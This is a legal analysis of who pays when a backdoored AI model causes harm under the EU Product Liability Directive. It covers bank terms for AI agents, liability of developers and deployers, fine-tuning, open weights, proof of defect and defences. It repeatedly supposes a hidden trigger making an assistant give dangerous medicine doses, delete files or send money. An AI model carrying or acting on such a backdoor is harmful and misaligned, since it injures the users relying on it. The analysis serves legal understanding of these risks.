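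The allegation about testing would be harder for a customer to make about a backdoored model. CrowdStrike's update crashed machines as soon as they loaded it, whereas a backdoored model passes ordinary tests, so a deployer would need to point to some other glaring failure, such as an ignored warning. The fraud claim is more helpful to customers because it shows that a specific promise in a contract can support a claim outside the contract. But Delta complained of unauthorised access to its computers, which fits the usual meaning of "back door" better than a model's learned behaviour does.

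### JPMorgan's terms for AI agents

Customers of a deployer may also face contractual limits from other companies. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported in October that if customers give their login details to an outside AI agent, JPMorgan Chase would leave them to bear the agent's financial losses.

JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated on 18 March, treats an AI agent's instructions as if the customer had given them personally. The customer is responsible if the agent misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. The bank accepts no duty to check whether the agent's transactions are appropriate, and it disclaims responsibility for the AI models behind the agent. This wording would easily cover a payment triggered by a hidden backdoor. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that chief executive Jamie Dimon told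 investors on 13 October that the bank was blocking such agents from customer accounts.

Other banks have followed. In November, Citi extended customers' responsibility to what hackers do with login details leaked from an agent, 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who should be liable for payments the agents authorise, according to Albu (2026) in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

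These terms may not fully bind American consumers. Regulation E, a federal rule, limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. Banks try to take payments outside that protection by defining everything an agent does as authorised. The rule's official interpretation partly supports them. As 송 explains, a customer who gives someone access is fully liable when that person exceeds what the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The interpretation's examples are relatives and colleagues, and it does not mention software. No court or regulator appears to have tested the banks' reading.

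Suppose the home-care assistant could also pay carers from a user's account, and its trigger caused it to send €5,000 to a stranger. Under terms like JPMorgan's, the bank would refuse to refund the user, who would have to claim from the deployer. The deployer could claim from the developer, but only up to the same €150,000 cap. If the official interpretation applied to software, the user could protect herself only by telling the bank to block the assistant before it made the payment, when she would have no reason to distrust it.

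## Whom the EU directive makes liable, and for which losses

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (the Directive), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives an injured user in the EU a claim that doesn't depend on any contract. It imposes strict liability for defective products and counts software as a product. But it compensates only people, and only for some kinds of loss. In the worked example, it covers €350,000 of the €2,750,000.

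### When and where it applies

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "9 December", but the 1985 directive it replaces covers only products launched before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. A correction published on 7 May 2026 fixed this.

Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had draft laws. France had reached only the stage of a working group and consultations, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

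Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). The act is the first full revision of German product liability law since 1989 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria had only a ministry draft as of 4 December.

Late transposition hurts the injured person, because a directive doesn't bind companies until a state writes it into national law. EU rules on cross-border cases generally apply the law of the country where she lives, if the product was on sale there. If that country is late, its courts must read existing law in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows, but she may still have to argue that software is a product.

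### Is a bare model software?

Article 4 lists software among products but doesn't define it. Recital 13 of the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives examples of software, including "AI systems", and covers software on a device, in the cloud or supplied as a service. Recitals explain the articles but don't bind the courts. So hosted access doesn't defeat the claim, although it did defeat Marquette University's attempt to rely on US sales law.

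However, a model alone may not be an AI system, because the EU AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. Recital 13 of the Directive also excludes information, such as the content of e-books or "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that weights are information too, much as it might call them data under the American Law Institute's Principles, but weights do harm only when a computer runs them, and the same recital describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Hacker and Holweg treat the Directive as covering models.

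In the worked example, the developer would gain little by winning this argument. Article 4 defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that is integrated into a product or connected with it. The model is therefore a component of the home-care assistant even if it isn't software. A hosted model may also be a "related service", a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions. Related services also count as components.

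Whether a bare model counts as a product matters more when a user connects a model she chose to someone else's app. Under recital 36, she can then sue the model's developer only if the model is a product in its own right.

The exclusion of information could also help the deployer, because a recommendation to take a dangerous dose of medicine is advice. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The EU Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper.

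The injured user would reply that the assistant generated her dose when it ran and that nobody had written it in advance. Her argument seems better, but no court appears to have decided this question for software.

### Models already on sale

A product is placed on the market when someone first supplies it in the EU as part of a business, whether for money or free of charge. EU guidance on product safety applies this test to each item, so a kettle made in 2027 to a 2020 design is a new product. The same might apply to model weights if each download counts as a separate item. A hosted model is harder to classify because every customer uses the same service.

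Suppose a developer began selling access to a model in June 2026, and the deployer launched its assistant on that model in March 2027. The assistant is a new product, so the Directive clearly applies to the deployer. The Directive doesn't settle whether it also applies to the developer. The developer would argue that its component was on the market before the Directive began to apply. The user could answer that the product that injured her was the assistant, and that a component's manufacturer is liable when the component makes the finished product defective.

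An update can also bring an old model under the new law. According to recital 40, a model counts as newly supplied on the day its developer substantially modifies it through an update. Smaller updates do not have this effect. Developers replace their hosted models so often that the problem of older models should fade within a few years.

The injured person must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, and no later than ten years after the launch or the latest substantial modification. If the assistant went on sale on 1 March 2027, the trigger fired in September 2031 and investigators traced the harm on 1 December 2031, she would have until 1 December 2034 to sue.

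Her claim would fail if the trigger stayed dormant for 11 years. The Directive extends the limit to 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge, but her injury would be immediate, even though the defect was slow to emerge.

### The companies a victim can sue

The deployer is the easiest party to hold liable. Article 4 defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on it, and the home-care company does both. It is also liable for a defective component if it integrated the component or agreed to have it integrated. ActuIA likewise concludes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable when the agent injures someone, even if the company was not at fault.

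A deployer with hosted access can't avoid liability by showing that the developer swapped the model after launch. Under the definition of "manufacturer's control", a component stays within the deployer's control if the deployer authorises someone else to supply its updates. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television that its maker presents as including a video app, although the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. The television maker and the app's maker are both liable for the app. A manufacturer does not consent merely by making it technically possible to connect other software or by recommending a brand.

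The developer is liable as the manufacturer of a component. Under Article 8(1)(b), the user must show that the model was defective, that it became part of the assistant within the deployer's control, and that it made the assistant defective. She doesn't need a contract with the developer or proof that the developer knew about the backdoor. If an outsider poisoned the training data, that doesn't reduce what the developer or the deployer owes her. Both may have defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered.

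Many developers are based outside the EU, and suing them can be slow and expensive. Article 8(1)(c) therefore adds the importer and the developer's authorised representative in the EU as defendants. An importer is whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market, which could be an Irish subsidiary that sells access to European customers. If a German deployer downloads weights directly from a Californian company's website, there may be no importer.

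The authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer, could then matter more. The AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, though it exempts many open-source models. That representative appears to fit the Directive's definition, which would make a firm hired to keep paperwork liable for the user's €300,000 injury. A firm taking on the role should probably ask for an indemnity and check that the developer can pay it.

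If there is neither an importer nor a representative, the Directive makes the fulfilment service provider liable. This is a company that does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, so a downloaded model won't have one.

A distributor is liable only if the victim can't identify any of these companies in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace that consumers would take to be the seller. An app store that names the home-care company within that month isn't liable.

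### When fine-tuning makes someone a manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. The home-care company is already liable because it sells the assistant under its own name. The rule matters more for a company that retrains the developer's model and licenses the result to deployers.

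If product safety rules set a threshold for a substantial change, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that changes an AI model enough to become its new "provider" under the AI Act should also count as its manufacturer under the Directive. They propose two tests for whether a change is significant enough, and meeting either one would normally be sufficient. The first is how much computing the change used, for which the European Commission's AI Office has proposed a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. The second is "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the change introduces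 new risks or makes existing ones worse.

Few deployers will come near the computing threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and a company fine-tunes it on 10 million. If each token takes about the same amount of computing, the threshold is roughly 5 trillion tokens, and the company has used one 500,000th of that. For most deployers, the outcome will therefore depend on the assessment of risk.

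Hacker and Holweg apply their approach to the common ways of adapting a model:

| Change to the model | New manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Instructions added to every prompt | Generally not, unless they introduce a major risk |
| Letting the model look up the company's own documents | Generally not, unless the documents are highly sensitive |
| Light fine-tuning | Generally not, unless it makes the model noticeably riskier |
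| Fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Yes |
| Extensive fine-tuning, or training on people's ratings of its answers | Yes |
| Removing safeguards by changing the weights | Yes |
| Training a smaller model to imitate it | Yes, because the result is a new model |

Under this approach, a company that retrained a general model to advise people about their medicines would probably become a manufacturer, since a mistake can injure someone. The paper gives a similar example, in which a company trains a chatbot on human feedback that leaves out the warning signs of a psychological crisis, and the chatbot then sometimes gives suicidal advice.

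The risk assessment works less well for a backdoor that the company adds by accident, as in the fine-tuning attack by Boisvert and colleagues. The company would see nothing unusual in its training examples and class the change as minor. A court that already knew about the injury would probably look at what the change did, so the company might learn only after the injury that it was a manufacturer.

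The words "outside the manufacturer's control" may matter as much as the size of the change. The Directive's definition of control includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. A company that fine-tunes a model through the developer's paid service seems to have the developer's consent, so the developer would remain the model's manufacturer. If the definition is read literally, a licence that lets anyone modify downloaded weights could have the same effect. Courts will probably require more specific consent, since otherwise a developer would be liable for changes made by thousands of strangers.

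A new manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is simple enough for a car but hard for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model. The best evidence would be that the trigger also works on the developer's original version.

Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by causation. The company that modified the model would be solely liable if the original model does not produce the harmful output, and the developer would be liable if the original produces it in a statistically significant number of cases. If both contributed, both would be liable. When the harm comes from a backdoor, the original and modified models have to be compared on inputs that include the trigger.

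### Open weights and the deployer that builds on them

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A publisher of weights has to meet both conditions to be exempt. Recital 14 describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute, so weights whose licence bars certain companies or uses may not qualify. It is also debatable whether weights published without the training data and code are open source.

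As under the Digital Content Directive, a publisher loses the exemption if it charges a price or uses personal data for anything beyond purposes such as improving security. Uploading software to an open repository is not in itself commercial, and supply by a non-profit organisation is in principle not commercial either.

The hard case is a large company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid cloud service. Such a release is probably commercial, because the Directive covers free products supplied in the course of business, and recital 26 mentions products given away in a sponsoring campaign. The company's "as is" licence would not protect it against an injured user.

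When a deployer builds a commercial product on an exempt publisher's open-source model, Recital 15 makes the deployer, not the publisher, liable for defects in the model. The deployer therefore has to pay the victim and has nobody to claim against under the Directive.

| Where the deployer got the model | Who is liable to the injured user | Whom the deployer can pursue under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
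| Hosted access or paid weights | The deployer, the developer, and a foreign developer's EU importer or representative | The developer and the others, subject to the contract |
| Free weights from a company promoting its paid services | The deployer and probably the company | Probably the company, subject to its licence |
| Non-commercial open-source weights | The deployer | Nobody |
| Weights that a hobbyist altered and uploaded again | The deployer, plus the original developer if the backdoor came from its commercially supplied model | The original developer, in that case only |

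The hobbyist in the last row is not liable because Article 8(2) requires commercial supply. The same could be true of the people who shared many of the altered models that Harabor and colleagues counted on Hugging Face.

If none of the liable companies can pay, the Directive allows member states to compensate victims through special schemes but doesn't require them to.

### Which losses count

Article 6 covers death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a user who was merely frightened by the assistant's advice would have no claim. Compensation covers the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. Victims can also receive money for pain and suffering if national law provides for it.

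The directive covers only losses suffered by natural persons, though someone else can sometimes bring the claim. A health insurer that paid the user's hospital bill may be able to take over her right to sue. An organisation can also claim on behalf of many users, which would help those who each lost a few hundred euros' worth of files. The new directive also drops the old one's exclusion of the first €500 of property damage.

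The Directive treats property and data differently when they are used for work. It excludes property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes, so if the trigger had wrecked a laptop that the user needed both at home and for her job, she could claim for it. It excludes data that have any professional use, so she could not claim for a spreadsheet that held both her household budget and her freelance invoices.

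The loss of data must also have caused a financial loss. A user who can restore her files from a backup at no cost has no financial loss, but if she has to pay to recover them, she can claim that cost. If the assistant had sent her medical records to a stranger and left the originals intact, she could claim nothing under the Directive and would have to rely on data protection law.

The Directive also excludes pure economic loss, so it would not help the user in the previous section whose assistant sent €5,000 from her account to a stranger. The same exclusion covers the care agency's lost profit, and the agency could not claim anyway because only natural persons can claim under the Directive.

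| Loss | Covered? | Recoverable amount |
|---|---|---|
| Injured user, €300,000 | Yes | €300,000 |
| Destroyed private files, €50,000 | Yes, if the users had no free backup | €50,000 |
| Care agency's lost profit, €400,000 | No | €0 |
| Deployer's recall and clean-up, €2,000,000 | No | €0 |
| Total, €2,750,000 | | €350,000, or about 13% |

The low share partly reflects the invented figures, since a backdoor that killed several people would reverse the proportions. But a backdoor in a coding assistant or a customer helpline would usually cause only economic loss, and the Directive would cover almost none of it.

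### Who pays in the end

If the deployer and the developer are both liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the victims can collect the whole €350,000 from either without working out who was more to blame. If one company is bankrupt, the other pays everything. The company that paid has a right of recourse against the other under Article 14.

The Directive leaves national law to decide how the developer and the deployer split the compensation. German law has traditionally divided it mainly according to who caused the damage, unless the companies agreed otherwise. If the backdoor came with the developer's model, a court might make the developer reimburse the deployer for the full €350,000. The deployer can't recover its own recall costs this way, because it never owed them to an injured person.

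Article 15 prevents companies from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability, but only "in relation to the injured person". National law can't limit it either, for example by setting a maximum sum. The users of the home-care assistant can therefore ignore any disclaimer in its terms of service. Article 15 doesn't stop the developer and the deployer from agreeing which of them will finally bear the cost.

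Standard licence terms do this in several ways, and the result can depend on whom the victims sue. The next table assumes that national law would otherwise put the whole €350,000 on the developer, that the contract terms are valid, and that they cover recourse claims. It also assumes that the deployer has not used up the liability cap by claiming for the recall.

| Contract between the companies | If the users sue the deployer | If the users sue the developer |
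|---|---|---|
| No relevant terms | The developer bears €350,000 | The developer bears €350,000 |
| Developer's liability capped at €150,000 | The developer bears €150,000 and the deployer €200,000 | The developer bears €350,000 |
| Same cap, and the deployer indemnifies the developer against users' claims | The developer bears €150,000 and the deployer €200,000 | The deployer bears €350,000 |
| Deployer gives up its right of recourse | The deployer bears €350,000 | The developer bears €350,000 |

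If users sue a developer directly, it can pass the cost on only through an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement. National limits on unfair terms still apply to all of these clauses.

### The special rule for small software makers

Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds someone else's software into its product can't seek recourse from the software's maker if it has waived that right by contract and the maker is a small enterprise or a microenterprise. EU rules define a small enterprise as one that, together with its linked companies, has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

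The size limit applies on the day the software maker places the component on the market. A laboratory with 40 staff and little revenue could therefore rely on such a waiver for its first model even if it had become a very large company by the time the backdoor was triggered. The big developers are far above the limit, so whether they may use a waiver depends on whether the rule implicitly reserves waivers for companies below it.

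A deployer would argue that Article 12(2) prevents larger software makers from obtaining a waiver, because its size limit would otherwise be pointless. The deployer could also cite Recital 54, which describes the rule as a way to support innovation by small firms, and argue that a developer worth hundreds of billions of euros doesn't need that support.

The developer has the stronger reply. Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, which generally lets businesses agree on how to share a loss, and the ban in Article 15 protects only the injured person. On this reading, Article 12(2) still has a purpose, because it guarantees small firms that a waiver will hold in every member state, while larger firms have to rely on national law. Recital 54 also notes that companies in some member states already used such agreements before the Directive.

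The German government seems to have taken a similar view. It left Article 12(2) out of its bill and wrote in the explanatory memorandum that a specific rule was unnecessary because existing contract law already provided for such agreements. Slovakia's draft also omitted the rule, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). Reed Smith advises companies to review their indemnity and recourse clauses, advice that would make little sense if large firms could no longer rely on them.

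Only the EU Court of Justice can settle the point, and a suitable case may take years to reach it. Even if the court accepted the deployer's reading, a developer could argue that a cap is not a waiver, since a cap of €150,000 leaves the deployer with part of its claim. Until the court rules, a deployer that signs a large developer's standard terms should expect to bear most of what it pays to injured users.

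## Proving the defect and escaping liability under the EU directive

The injured user of the home-care assistant can sue both the deployer and the developer for her €300,000. Article 10(1) of the Directive requires her to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that either defendant was careless or that the defect was a backdoor, and her case may be stronger if she doesn't try to prove the backdoor.

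### What makes the assistant defective

Under Article 7 of the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, the product's ability to keep learning, and cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. Recital 30 bases the standard on what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a particular user's expectations don't matter.

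The companies would probably argue that everyone knows language models make mistakes, but that is a weak argument for advice about medicines, especially when the intended users need care at home and may be unable to check a dose. A notice telling users to consult a doctor wouldn't be enough, because under recital 31 a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The deployer's recall would count as evidence against the deployer, though under recital 34 a court can't presume a defect from a recall alone.

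If the claimant can show that there was a backdoor, she can also rely on recital 32, under which a cybersecurity vulnerability can itself make a product defective. Under the same recital, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. That rule concerns products that keep learning after sale, so it fits a backdoor only loosely, because a model with fixed weights develops no new behaviour. She could instead use the recital's broader point that people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour.

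The companies have a better case if the trigger is a strange string that an attacker had to place on a web page. No software resists every attack, and the public isn't entitled to expect it to. The claimant would answer that this attack worked only because the model already contained a hidden instruction to act on that string.

### Getting the evidence

Article 9 lets the court order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible. Her medical records and a saved message from the assistant would probably be enough. She would want the deployer to disclose the log of the conversation, the instructions and documents it gave the model, the version in use that day and any similar complaints. She would want the developer to disclose a stored copy of that version, its test results and its records of screening the training data.

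The claimant should sue both the model's developer and the deployer, because Article 9 covers only evidence at a defendant's disposal. A deployer with hosted access doesn't have the model's weights, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. Recital 42 of the adopted directive rules out non-specific searches, so a request for all the training data would probably fail. It does allow a court to order a company to compile a document that doesn't exist yet. It is less clear whether a court could order the developer to run new experiments on its model, since the recital refers only to compiling or classifying available evidence. National rules on court-appointed experts may fill that gap.

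The developer can't refuse to disclose evidence simply because it is a trade secret, but the court can restrict who sees it or give the other side a redacted version. The companies can also request evidence from the claimant, such as her prescriptions and other messages to the assistant.

### When nobody knows the trigger

If investigators never work out which phrase set off the backdoor, they could send the user's last messages to the model again. But language models usually vary their answers, and a trigger may not work every time. If it works with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a trigger that works 5% of the time, that is 40% after ten attempts and 81% after 32. A few harmless replies are therefore weak evidence against a backdoor, and investigators can't test the original model at all if the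 developer has replaced it and kept no copy.

She may not need to reproduce the failure. Under Article 10(2)(c), a court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An assistant that deletes files without being asked comes fairly close. A dangerous dose is less obvious, because it looks like ordinary advice until somebody compares it with the prescription. The companies could argue that a malfunction isn't obvious if it takes a pharmacist to recognise it. That seems a harsh reading, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

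If the message is gone, she can turn to Article 10(4). The court must presume a defect if she shows that one is likely and if, despite disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The same rule applies to causation. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity and doesn't require her to explain how the AI system works. But she still needs evidence that a defect is likely, such as reports of similar advice from other users.

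| What she has | Presumption she could use | What the companies would say |
|---|---|---|
| A saved message recommending the dose | Obvious malfunction | The error wasn't obvious, or she entered the wrong medicine |
| No message, but similar reports from other users | Excessive difficulty and a likely defect | Those users had a different version |
| A company that won't hand over its logs | Failure to disclose | The logs no longer exist |
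| Only her own account | Probably none | Nothing makes a defect likely |

Missing logs are a particular problem for the claimant. Failing to disclose evidence leads to a presumption of defect, but a company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days can say it has nothing left to disclose. Recital 46 helps the claimant only if the law required the product to keep logs and the product was unable to do so.

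Once the claimant has proved the defect, the court must presume causation under Article 10(3) if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. Under Recital 47, the court judges what is typical mainly from similar cases. There are few cases of backdoors, but an overdose is a typical result of being told to take too much medicine, so she should describe the defect as dangerous dosage advice rather than as a backdoor.

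The companies can rebut each of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that the assistant gave the right dose. A clean scan of the model wouldn't rebut a saved message that gives the wrong dose.

The companies may have more reason than she does to raise the possibility of a backdoor. If the assistant gave bad advice because of an ordinary, well-known weakness of language models, they can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered it. They could claim that about a carefully hidden backdoor, but they would have to prove it, which is difficult if they don't know the trigger either.

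### Breaking a safety rule

Article 10(2)(b) also presumes a defect if she shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, is the closest thing in EU law to a duty to keep out backdoors. It requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent and detect attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components (text published by activeMind.legal). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, helps her show that this requirement is meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. Its recital 37 includes unpredictable model behaviour and vulnerability to outside attack among the risks that the high-risk rules address.

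A breach would still be hard to prove. As the law firm Lewis Silkin points out, the measures need only be appropriate to the risks and circumstances, so a company that screened carefully and missed the backdoor may have complied. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. The duty also falls on the provider of the high-risk system, here the home-care company, even if it has only hosted access to the model.

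The assistant may not be high-risk anyway. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses such as exam scoring, recruitment, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, and a medicine reminder is none of these. The omnibus also narrowed "safety component" to exclude functions that only assist users or add convenience. But an assistant sold to recommend doses is probably a medical device that needs outside certification, which would make it high-risk.

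Article 55 of the AI Act has imposed testing and security duties on developers of the most capable models since 2 August 2025, though developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before then. The developer would argue that Article 55 concerns large-scale "systemic" risks, not one person's overdose. The user could reply that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and safety that spreads through the supply chain. A poisoned model used in thousands of products fits that definition well, but her own injury may not.

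The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, covers hardware and software that connect directly or indirectly to another device or a network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. It requires manufacturers to design their products securely, fix vulnerabilities and check the components they buy. The Act probably covers a home-care app unless the app is a medical device, which has its own rules. It is less clear whether the Act covers a hosted model that another company runs.

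Most of these duties don't apply yet. The omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's timeline gives the dates for the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Duty | Applies from | Products already on the market |
|---|---|---|
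| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Older models must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Covered |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Generally exempt unless substantially modified later |
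| AI Act, high-risk products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |

Suppose the assistant went on sale on 1 March 2027 and the trigger fired on 1 November. The Directive would apply, but the deployer would not yet have any duty under Article 15 or the main part of the Cyber Resilience Act. The gap can also last much longer than the table suggests. Under recital 39 of the omnibus, a company can keep selling new units of an existing type and model without complying, as long as the design stays the same. If the assistant never changed, the claimant would have the same difficulty with a trigger that fired in 2031. But a deployer that keeps replacing the underlying model will probably lose the exemption, although it may dispute whether a new model is a significant change to the design.

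The reporting duty is unlikely to fill the gap. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, since September, companies have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty depends on what the company knows, and that nobody has to search through old products. The duty would help her most if the company had learned of an earlier attack on another customer and kept quiet.

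Older laws may be more useful. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the EU's medical device rules, which already apply, contain cybersecurity requirements too. If the home-care company marketed its assistant as a dosage adviser and never had it certified, she could prove that breach from public records, without knowing anything about the model. Reed Smith also suggests that courts may presume a defect when a company can't show that it met its security duties. That reading is probably too generous to claimants, because Article 10(2)(b) requires them to demonstrate the breach.

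Even without a presumption, a court can treat the postponed rules as some evidence of the safety people may expect. The companies would reply that legislators postponed the rules on purpose.

### Does one backdoor condemn every copy?

Suppose another victim, a customer of a different product, has already proved the same model contained a backdoor. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar problem in Boston Scientific (C-503/13), a case about heart implants sold in Germany. The manufacturer's quality checks had shown that some pacemakers and defibrillators might fail. The company advised doctors to replace the pacemakers, and health insurers sued for the cost of the operations (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Quando um dispositivo médico apresenta um defeito potencial*, 2015). Nobody had shown that the particular devices removed from the patients were faulty.

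The court held that every device of that model could count as defective. It stressed the patients' vulnerability and the products' "abnormal potential for damage" (quoted in Sanchez-Graells, *Don't skip a beat*). The manufacturer also had to pay for replacing the pacemakers.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, limits it to products that are used by vulnerable people and have an abnormally high potential for harm. The law firm Michelmores also doubts that it extends beyond healthcare. Another firm, Hunton, regretted that the court's language was broad enough to cover any product. Recital 30 of the Directive now supports the rule for products that create especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices. But the recital refers to a product from the same series "already proven to be defective", which may be a stricter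 test than the potential defect that sufficed in Boston Scientific.

The user may hardly need the ruling, because every exact copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same backdoor, whereas only some of the pacemakers would have failed. An expert can confirm that two copies match in a few minutes by comparing their digital fingerprints. The ruling could matter more if the developer has released several versions and can't say which contain the backdoor, or if the deployer has fine-tuned its copy. The user would then argue that these models all belong to one series, and a court would be more likely to accept that argument for a home-care assistant than for a tool for writing advertisements.

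Proving that her copy contained the backdoor doesn't prove that the backdoor caused her injury. If the known trigger makes the model write insecure code, that is weak evidence that the backdoor caused an overdose. The ruling also doesn't compensate users who were never harmed. The pacemaker patients needed surgery, but a user who has to switch to another assistant has suffered no injury.

### Saying that the defect arose later

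A company escapes liability under Article 11(1)(c) if it proves that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. This defence fails for a backdoor from poisoned training data, because the backdoor was already in the model then, although its effect came later.

Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that hosts its model therefore can't escape liability by proving that a later version introduced the backdoor. The deployer can't either, because the hosted model counts as within its control too.

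The defence is more realistic for a developer whose weights someone else altered after delivery. If investigators know the trigger and the original file doesn't respond to it, the developer should win. If nobody knows the trigger, the developer, which has the burden of proof, will struggle to show that its own version was clean. The claimant might also argue that any developer able to publish a corrected version still has control, but a court may well reject that argument because it would make developers responsible for files they can no longer reach.

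Under the Directive, a company cannot use the later-defect defence if it could have fixed a vulnerability with an update and didn't, even if it did nothing wrong at first. A developer that learned of the backdoor in June and left the model running until it injured someone in November would lose the defence. Recital 51 expressly states that the Directive does not impose a duty to supply security updates, although Reed Smith describes it as imposing a continuing one.

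As the maker of a component, the developer can also try to show under Article 11(1)(f) that the fault lay in the deployer's design. For example, the deployer may have let the assistant delete files without asking for confirmation, or pass on doses without checking them against the prescription. These criticisms are reasonable, but the harmful instruction still came from the model, so the defence would probably work only if the assistant would have been dangerous with a clean model too.

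### A defect that nobody could have discovered

The most important defence for a hidden backdoor is the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). A company isn't liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, that state is measured by the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to the 1985 directive in Commission v United Kingdom (1997), adding that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

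A deployer with hosted access can therefore fail to establish the defence even though it never had the weights and so couldn't have scanned them. The defence depends on what science could discover, regardless of whether the deployer could apply that science.

The first case is a fixed-phrase backdoor in an assistant launched in March 2027. Microsoft's scanner, which catches most such backdoors, had been public for a year by then, so the user would argue that the defect was discoverable. The developer would reply that Microsoft tested the scanner only on far smaller models, and that it missed some backdoors even in those. But the developer has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, and it can run the scanner on a stored copy of the model. If the scanner finds the trigger, the defence fails. If it doesn't, the developer must still explain why other published methods, or a check of its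 own training data, would also have missed the backdoor.

The dosage backdoor is a harder case because Microsoft's scanner would probably have missed it. The developer could call experts to testify that no published tool reliably detects harmful medical advice behind an unknown trigger. The user could point to the test by Kane and colleagues, which requires only a guess at the harmful behaviour. The developer would answer that the method is still experimental. A court would have to decide whether a defect "could be discovered" if a promising but unproven method might have found it.

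A claimant can also argue that the danger was known even if this particular backdoor was not, because researchers have written about backdoors in neural networks since 2017. In 1995 the Bundesgerichtshof refused the development risks defence to a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded and injured a child. Manufacturers knew that bottles could have hairline cracks, and it didn't matter that they couldn't find every one. An English court reached a similar result in A v National Blood Authority (2001), under the law that implemented the 1985 directive. Doctors knew that donated blood could carry hepatitis C but had no test for individual bags. However, a court in Amsterdam accepted the defence in 1999 for HIV-infected blood that available tests couldn't identify.

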